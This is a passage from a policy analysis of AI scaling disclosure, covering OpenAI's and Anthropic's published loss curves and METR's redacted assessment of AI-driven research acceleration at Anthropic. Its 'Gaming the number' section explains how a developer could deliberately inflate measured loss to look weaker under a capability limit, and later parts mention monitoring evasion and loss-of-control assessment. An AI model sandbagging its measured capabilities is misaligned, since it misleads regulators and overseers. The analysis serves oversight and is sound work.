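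A company can publish next month what it withheld today, but it can't withdraw a recipe that others have copied. This favours a strict rule for publishing recipes and data methods, perhaps with a veto for the people responsible for safety. A month's delay in publishing a trend or a score on a dangerous task may use up most of the warning it provides, so a majority vote that includes people outside the company suits these results better. It would also help to set a deadline after which the company publishes unless the group has voted against it, so that one hesitant manager can't block the release by not answering.

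## Publishing the trend while keeping the recipe: the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, OpenAI published a scaling trend but kept the recipe behind it secret. Anthropic did the same twelve days later. The two releases are the best evidence so far on whether a company can warn outsiders of a jump in capability without telling rivals how to achieve it.

### What OpenAI published

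On November 22, Pachocki published a chart of pretraining loss for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, including one the company hadn't released. He describes a language model as a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He thinks most other techniques in modern AI draw on the intelligence that pretraining produces, so outsiders who want to understand AI's progress should track how well models predict. He also wanted developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, that no company would cross until it could monitor its models well enough. Companies can hardly negotiate such limits while each keeps its loss secret, so he accepted the competitive disadvantage of publishing first.

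OpenAI measured all the models on the same snapshot of its internal code. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the loss values that Pachocki linked to particular abilities. The middle column of the table gives e^(−loss), the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|
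| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown new abilities, which existing tests may not cover |

Between GPT-4 and a model that solves famous open problems, the typical probability rose by only seven percentage points.

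Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capability would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 isn't much help because it names no task, so almost any new ability would seem to confirm it.

The chart gives losses and dates, but no compute, model sizes or training data. Raschka praised OpenAI's transparency but wanted the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would have brought it close to a fitted scaling law. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement either, because the test code is private. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish it, because later models would probably train on it and could then score well from memory.

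OpenAI had already used internal code for its GPT-4 forecast in 2023, so it doesn't seem to have picked this kind of text to make the chart look good. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a later conversation about GPT-4.5, reports that OpenAI's researchers called the company's codebase their best held-out test and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). But the snapshot itself may be newer, since overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) describes it as the "current main evaluation dataset".

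### METR's calculation

Two days after the chart appeared, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it that meet at a break. The data covered 13 models. The fit placed the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before it and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, so the acceleration doesn't depend on that model.

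OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 at the earlier rate, but only about one year at the later rate. A forecaster starting from a model at 0.76 would expect a model in Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 range after roughly three years at the earlier rate, but within five or six months at the later one.

The factor of seven is less certain than the acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later wrote that loss had fallen four to ten times faster, depending on how the trend is fitted. The range is wide because the earlier rate is close to zero. If the new rate is 0.156 a year, an earlier rate of 0.039 gives a ratio of four and one of 0.016 gives a ratio of ten, though the two earlier rates differ by only 0.023.

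Loss also didn't fall steadily before 2026. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then barely moved. Mowshowitz finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that had a loss of about 0.876 in February 2025, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary.

Counting only record lows is another way to measure the change. OpenAI's best loss fell by about 0.017 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, then by about 0.067 a year until November 2026, if the model at 0.76 was the best by then. That is about a fourfold acceleration, at the bottom of METR's range. This estimate understates how suddenly the change came, because it spreads the improvement over most of 2025, when OpenAI set no new record.

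### Possible explanations

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the chart's shape came from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. With a small test set, a difference of 0.002 between two models means little. But all the models were tested on the same code, so an unusual selection of files would affect them similarly, and chance alone is unlikely to have produced a fall in loss of more than 0.1.

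A change in tokens could distort the chart more seriously. OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. Suppose the new vocabulary covers the same code with 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, so an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96. That would cancel out more than two years of progress at the old rate, making 2023 to 2025 look flatter than they were and the later break look sharper. The switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain why loss fell in 2026. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token removes the problem, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the vocabulary.

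Ord also objected to the use of code, because developers have trained recent models on more of it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, on code and on a mixture of other sources, correcting for differences in tokens and using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results agreed closely, but results on individual datasets agreed less consistently, and OpenAI used a single codebase. He also tested other companies' models, so his results can't rule out that OpenAI changed its training mixture in 2026. If OpenAI's own models helped write some of the code in the snapshot, newer models might also predict that code especially well.

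A more convincing explanation is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that METR should have included this hypothesis and that other explanations must improve on it. Industry observers widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new base model called Spud as two years of research coming together at once. GPT-6.2 seems to have followed five or six months later, which is enough time for another very large training run, since outsiders estimate that one takes three or four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together and used computing power it previously couldn't.

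The chart fits this account fairly well. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 model GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so part of the rapid fall was OpenAI regaining a level it had reached a year earlier. The rest of the fall went well below any previous model. gw doesn't claim to be certain of the explanation. It is also less reassuring than it may sound, because a regulator has to prepare for the same model whether OpenAI achieved the improvement in six months or accumulated it over two years.

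Pachocki suggests a more worrying possibility. 杨 reports him saying that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms as well as helping with monitoring, and that research on these algorithms could bring a rush of fundamental advances as early as 2027. If AI was already speeding up the work in early 2026, loss should keep falling quickly. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the decline should slow once it has used up the stored improvements. The next two or three models will provide better evidence than another fit to the existing ones.

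Capability scores give a similar reason to be cautious about treating a break in one company's trend as a change in the whole field. In a late 2026 comment on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argued that progress on the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index, had roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI and once at Anthropic, at different times. OpenAI's speed-up came in 2024 with its first reasoning models, which use large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Because each company led the field after its own speed-up, an observer could mistake two separate doublings for a fourfold acceleration of the frontier.

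Figures for compute would help to choose between these explanations. With losses alone, outsiders can't even estimate the combined effect of larger training runs and better methods, because it depends on the irreducible loss, E. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows this value, and that near the limit a small fall in loss could bring a large gain in intelligence. As an illustration, suppose loss above the limit shrinks with compute at the rate implied by Epoch AI's corrected Chinchilla fit, in proportion to C^(−0.178). Going from 0.91 to 0.76 then takes the same gain as multiplying compute by

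((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.178)

| Assumed value of E | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5× |
| 0.50 | 13× |
| 0.65 | about 125× |

The exponent comes from experiments on general text, so the multiples for code could be quite different. But the wide range limits what anyone can infer from the chart, including a rival trying to work out how far behind it is.

### Anthropic's reply

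Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their losses too. On December 4, Kaplan released Anthropic's curve. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased internal models dated August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model had a much lower loss than the models before it. It also scored clearly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's version of the capability index (AECI).

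METR updated its analysis after seeing this curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may come from the years before, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat. This supports the idea that OpenAI was partly catching up, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's recent speed-up.

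The two curves don't show which company has the better base model, because each company measures loss on its own code, and some code is much easier to predict. Kaplan therefore compares only the slopes, according to oaoage. But the slopes also depend on the choice of text. If half the tokens in one company's test are standard phrases that every model predicts perfectly, and the other half are as difficult as the other company's test, the same models will have half the loss on the first test, and that loss will fall half as fast. The date of a sharp bend in a curve is easier to compare, because the choice of text doesn't usually move it.

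Kaplan's main objection to relying on loss is that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. He paired losses from OpenAI's chart with AECI scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and they score far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's own models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had about the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

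Someone who watched only OpenAI's loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, even though the difference between GPT-4o and o1 equals about a year of progress. The ECI scores of the best models have been rising by about 16.6 points a year. The ECI and AECI scales seem similar, since Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI score of 147, close to its AECI score.

Ivanov's experiment gives a better idea of how much progress doesn't show up in loss. He took 19 open-weight models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted their ECI scores to their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) therefore wouldn't appear on a chart of loss. Ivanov isn't sure that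 the same share applies to the leading closed models.

Since February 2026, the mismatch at OpenAI has reversed. Loss fell much faster, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's best models rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year, close to the usual rate. On December 5, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, for example by reasoning through many steps. OpenAI may have relied more on that skill at some times and more on better base models at others, while benchmark scores rose steadily. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation, and Techkoll points out that METR reviews research notes like this one less thoroughly than its reports.

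### Gaming the number

Kaplan also warned that a company can change its measured loss through how it sets up training or formats the test. It can do this without trying to mislead anyone. For instance, if a company starts giving its model whole files rather than short extracts, the model has more context to predict from and its loss falls.

A company that wanted to look stronger could train on text similar to the test. One that faced a limit on loss would want to look weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, yet it could otherwise be highly capable.

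Subtler changes would be harder to notice. Suppose a developer trains its model to give the correct token a probability of one in a million at 1% of positions, where it would otherwise have given 50%. The average loss rises by

0.01 × (13.8 − 0.7) = 0.13

which is nearly the whole difference between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. The developer could remove the quirk in later training and sell a model with its full abilities.

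This is one reason Kaplan wants several measures. According to oaoage, he proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. These measures are closer to what overseers worry about, but they depend more on judgment, especially the last, and a developer could hold back on them too. Loss is still useful alongside them, because a sudden change in loss without a change in the other scores gives outsiders something specific to ask about.

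### How to publish a useful curve

The trend is the right layer to publish. A company should include every base model it trains above a stated size, or at least explain how it chose the ones on the chart, since leaving out failures can make progress look smoother than it was. It should use the same test text for all of them and run the older models again if it changes the text. The following details would make the curve much easier to interpret:

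| Detail | What readers can check with it | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Type of text, dates of the files and how the company kept them out of training | Whether a model had seen or helped write the test | Very small |
| Loss per byte and the amount of context | Whether a new vocabulary or test format moved the curve | Very small |
| Size of the test set and margin of error | Whether small differences mean anything | Very small |
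| Date when pretraining ended | Whether a delayed release looks like a sudden jump | Small |
| Capability score of the finished model | How much progress came from later training | Small |
| Loss on a recent public text | Whether the result depends on private code, and how companies compare | Moderate |
| Approximate training compute | Whether the company trained longer or more efficiently | Larger |

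Reporting loss on the same public text would make companies' results much easier to compare. If the text was written after all their models had finished training, as Ivanov's was, none of the models could have memorized it. But each company would also see exactly where it stood, which could encourage cutting corners in a close race. Approximate compute is more sensitive because rivals could use it with the losses to fit a scaling law. A company could give that figure to a regulator and publish the rest.

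Readers should trust a curve more if it contains results the company would rather not advertise. OpenAI's chart revealed, for example, that nearly three years of pretraining had brought almost no improvement, apart from GPT-4.5. Outsiders also drew their own conclusions from it. METR calculated the acceleration, and Kaplan used the same numbers to argue that loss was a poor basis for a limit. A chart would be little more than advertising if it had no scale, used a new test for each model or started just before a large improvement.

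Publishing on a fixed schedule would help too. A company could name its test text now and promise to publish a new loss value every six months, whether or not the news was good. Each time, it could also forecast the next value.

### What rivals and overseers learned

Rivals learned that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and then recovered, and that the company had an even better model it hadn't released. If gw is right, attentive competitors already knew most of this. Rivals learned nothing about how OpenAI achieved the improvement, and they can't place their own models on OpenAI's scale without the test code. The chart might persuade some of them to spend more on pretraining, but Raschka expected the largest developers to keep investing in it anyway.

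In return, OpenAI learned within two weeks how quickly Anthropic's loss was falling and that Anthropic had three stronger models in reserve. Simple race models don't include this kind of return for the company that publishes first. But one exchange between two companies that both say they want limits isn't much evidence that others would reciprocate.

Rivals probably learned more from a remark about compute than from either curve. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on social media at about the same time that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many of them far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier, 机器之心 reports. The 10^26 figure is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. McCandlish didn't explain how Anthropic had done it, but a competitor with larger training runs and weaker models now knows that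 far more efficient methods exist, and has a good reason to look for them.

McCandlish's remark is also valuable to regulators, who might otherwise have assumed that models this capable needed far more compute. A reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, like the one in the revoked American order, would have missed most of these models.

Overseers also learned how far released models can lag behind internal ones. Anthropic's August model was still unreleased in early December, more than three months later, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months. Forecasters can now account for the faster fall in loss, though they still don't know its cause or which abilities will follow. On balance, the two charts helped overseers more than competitors.

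Neither group can verify the numbers, because both companies measured their own models on private code. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contained similar loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he is right, METR could check Anthropic's published curve against those figures.

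## Showing the evidence to an outside assessor: METR's work inside Anthropic

A company that won't publish its training runs or compute figures can still show them to an outsider who agrees to keep them secret and publish only a conclusion. The fullest example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. To find out how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's work on better ones, METR had to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving and work out whether compute, staff, new methods or AI assistance explained the change.

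### What METR saw

METR's work inside Anthropic ran for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data that companies rarely publish, covering benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR's own list of this data, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

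The scores of unreleased models were especially useful. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz points out that adding the internal models to the chart refutes the argument, which someone could make from the public models alone, that Anthropic had made one jump, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the internal models also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had given in an earlier document, to about 1.9.

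METR got more access than it had expected, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores that Anthropic supplied. Any mistake in Anthropic's testing would carry over into METR's estimate.

METR took no payment for the assessment. Anthropic gave it free tokens, which are credits for running AI models, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR relies on donations and refuses any that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

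However, rules about money don't remove METR's need for access. METR is known for seeing inside AI companies, which gives it a reason not to annoy them. The record so far is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It particularly criticised the sample size of the report's staff survey and the framing of its questions. Three months later, Anthropic let METR see far more than before.

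### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. They relied partly on evidence that readers can't see. The public evidence is mainly the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. For each estimate, the last column below shows how many months of progress at the earlier pace Anthropic now makes in a year.

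| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) | 24 (16 to 36) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| The same, 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| The same, with other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Brinsa reports that changing one of those assumptions, how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, moves the result between 1.1 and 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At the low end, there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

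Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a substantial jump with Mythos, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. dprkay agrees with METR's argument against a jump with no change of pace afterwards. But if part of the gain was a single jump, Anthropic's present pace is less than 1.9 times the old one, and a forecaster who extends METR's line will expect too much from the next models.

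### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without that contribution, they would be improving at about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI makes current progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The true effect is probably somewhat larger, because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025.

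METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The 80% figure is much less certain. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. One person said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try many more with AI's help.

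In informal polls on Slack, where staff voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Even if it were accurate, it would be compatible with a much smaller overall effect. Suppose half the time a project takes is people's own work and the other half is waiting for training runs. Making the first half 12 times faster speeds up the whole project by

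1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

Nearly all of the remaining delay is waiting, so improving the assistant further would hardly help unless it also made the runs fewer or shorter.

nostalgebraist, who noticed that OpenAI's progress had doubled in speed about a year before Anthropic's, doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's break at all. In 2024, coding agents weren't good enough for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speed-up. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later.

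The figure of 1.4 for all developers roughly fits this account, because METR's baseline period began in March 2024 and so includes most of the time after OpenAI's speed-up. Pooling the companies raises the earlier rate and makes the later change look smaller. But the two explanations overlap, since METR also thinks causes other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025. They differ mainly on what was sustaining the pace in October 2026.

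More data may show whether the faster progress came from a one-time change in training method or from AI assistance. A one-time change would produce a faster but steady rate, and nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line after each company's break. If AI assistance is the cause and keeps improving, the line should keep bending upwards. One year of noisy scores is too little to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic's records of how much reinforcement learning it did and what it gained from it would be better evidence. METR saw metrics of that kind, but readers of its report can't check what they imply for this dispute.

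### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could say whether the company had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR wrote that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

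METR listed in a table which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It says the table and remarks elsewhere in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is more useful than blacking out text without explanation, because readers can see which conclusions have public support and which require trusting METR. But METR also found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they were meant to hide. For example, if a company has started measuring something unusual about its training runs, even the name of the measurement could give a rival an idea.

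Anthropic's redaction of the analysis of possible bottlenecks is probably the greatest loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found nothing obvious that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. A regulator needs the redacted analysis to judge whether a twofold speed-up might become fourfold, but a competitor could use it to decide where to spend money. Publishing a short list of the obstacles METR considered, with its view of each, would have given the regulator much of the benefit, though it would also have revealed a little to competitors.

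Some of the redactions were surely reasonable. A good training recipe or data method can save a rival months of work, and Anthropic had no reason to reveal one merely because an assessor had seen it. But readers can't tell how much of the redacted material would have revealed such methods. Anthropic also gives commercial sensitivity as a reason for redacting, and a fact can hurt a company's business without helping anyone build a better model.

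METR's earlier work followed quite different rules. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's redactions to its 2025 report on sabotage risks and found them justified on balance. For Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR did not review whether the company was right to leave out internal tests and surveys that the report relied on. According to METR's announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies in a pilot that spring (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it says otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

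The strictest terms applied to a smaller job, the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. METR expected different terms in future, and Anthropic has since given up its veto over METR's risk analyses, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

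Anthropic can no longer stop METR from publishing, which is an improvement. But METR told readers less in November 2026 than in 2025 about whether redactions were justified. In the later report, it gave Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could show other companies how to go faster.

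Within about a month, Anthropic published its own loss curve, and McCandlish disclosed roughly how much compute most of its 2026 models had needed. Outsiders also can't check whether the redacted passages contained similar figures, but if they did, the company decided within weeks that releasing them was acceptable.

### Two versions of the August risk report

METR's access exposed one important difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate the factor implied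 by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97.

The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but conveyed its uncertainty poorly, because a reader would not have known how close the guess was to two or that Anthropic considered a higher value plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public report did express some doubt, though. Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic had become less confident because its models were nearing the top of its most concrete tests, which left little room to measure further improvement.

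The wording matters because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold to decide when automated research calls for more precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which an outsider with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

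This factor of two measures something different from the one in METR's November assessment. In August, Anthropic was comparing the pace of its research with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's 1.9 is the ratio of recent growth in capability scores to earlier growth, whatever the cause. A company could double its rate of progress by hiring, with no help from AI. It could also get twice as much research done and see its scores rise at the old rate, if new ideas had become harder to find. Anyone quoting "twice as fast" from either document should specify the comparison.

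The August case is the best argument for letting an assessor read private documents. METR corrected the public's impression with only two short quotations and a number, none of which would help a rival train a model. Anthropic let METR publish them, although they made Anthropic's own report look worse.

### Terms that would make the arrangement more reliable

METR set out a general plan in October 2026, shortly before it finished its work at Anthropic. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three parts. The first covers a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. The second covers whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught. The third, which METR carried out at Anthropic, covers how much automation speeds up the growth of capabilities. The table compares the terms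 of that assessment with those its weaknesses suggest for the next one.

| Term | METR at Anthropic in 2026 | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Questions and main measurements that the assessor publishes before starting |
| Access | Internal records and interviews, with requests that Anthropic could decline | The same, plus tests on the models and a public list of the kinds of request the company refused |
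| Redaction | Any non-public information | Only details that would speed up rivals or help attackers, with a reason for each |
| Right to disclose redactions | Whether they exist and whether findings depend on them | Also whether the assessor thinks each one justified |
| Timing | Publication one week after the work ended | A fixed deadline for the report and a review date for each redaction |
| Funding | No payment, but free tokens | The same, with access for a fixed term that the company can't cut short over a finding |

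Publishing the questions first makes it harder for a company to steer an assessor towards the results that look best. METR's plan does this in general terms. For a scaling assessment, METR could say in advance that it will report the change in the AECI, the change in pretraining loss at equal compute, and the share of the gain that came from reinforcement learning. If the company redacts one of these results, readers will know which one is missing.

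A list of refused requests would help for the same reason. The right to disclose redactions covers only material that METR saw and then had to leave out, and readers also need to know about material it never got. A company with something to hide would do better to refuse a request quietly than to hand over the data and redact it, because METR can disclose the redaction in its report.

Direct access to models would let METR rerun some of Anthropic's tests and check the scores. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. (Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation work.) A second assessor who could run the same tests would be a useful check on the first.

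This may soon become easier. On October 15, two weeks before METR finished its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team access much like an employee's. The team has company computers and desks and can use internal tools. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

Working on the company's own equipment also lowers the risk of a leak, because each assessor that keeps secrets on its own systems gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR (2026) reports two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

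One week between finishing the work and publishing is fast for a report that a company first has to check for secrets. The review of the August risk report was slower, coming out on November 5, when the July 15 models were just over sixteen weeks old. At 1.9 times its earlier rate of progress, Anthropic would have done in that time what used to take about seven months. An assessor could reduce the delay by publishing the answer to one urgent question, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold, before the rest of the report is ready.

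Redactions should also come up for review, perhaps every six months. A data method that would have helped competitors in November may be common knowledge by the summer. By the estimates given earlier, rivals take about four to ten months to rediscover ordinary results, so few secrets probably need protection for years. The company could ask to extend a redaction if it explained to the assessor why the detail was still valuable.

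### A verdict that readers can't check

Even with better terms, the public would have to trust the assessor's verdict. METR's findings are credible partly because some of them went against its staff's expectations. Mowshowitz notes that the METR researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A different team might have settled on 1.4 or 2.5 from the same material. So Cotra's objection to relying on experts' assurances applies even to a careful and honest assessor.

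People who repeat METR's verdict also tend to leave out its uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before, omitting the limitation to well-specified tasks and the range of 1.3 to 3. If the data had been published, other researchers could at least have responded with their own estimates, as they did when OpenAI released its loss chart. For METR's assessment, they had little more than the AECI scores to work with.

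The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so shutting METR out altogether would be embarrassing. But Anthropic could still decline more requests, redact more or choose another evaluator. Competitors that don't let outside evaluators in avoid awkward findings.

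The journalist Kelsey Piper has therefore proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence. Mowshowitz supports this. He would have liked fewer redactions but thought them worth accepting to get the report at all. He wants Congress to see the full version and whatever else Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know about the acceleration. The case for a subpoena is fairly strong. Anthropic says that it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and that they are serious, and lawmakers can hardly write sensible rules about AI that speeds up its own development without examining the best evidence of it.

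The main danger of a subpoena is that it would punish Anthropic for giving METR pretraining and reinforcement learning data it had no obligation to share. If Congress orders Anthropic to surrender everything METR saw, other developers may decide to keep assessors out or to put less in writing. Congress could avoid much of this by sending the same demand to all leading developers, whether or not they had invited an assessor. It would also need help from METR or similar experts to interpret the data, since even the people who spent eleven weeks with it found that hard.

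On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee on business, innovation, science and trade in Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity can be a good reason not to publish material, but not to keep it from a committee that would read it in private. Anthropic's stated worry about speeding up other developers would apply to that request only if the committee leaked the report.

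## Disclosing to governments and rival developers in confidence

Parliamentary committees, regulators, testing agencies and competing developers could each receive a scaling result on condition that they keep it confidential. Unlike an outside assessor, a government can delay a release, demand better security or move its own systems out of danger. A rival can adjust its plans, and its researchers are more likely than most officials to notice when a result looks wrong.

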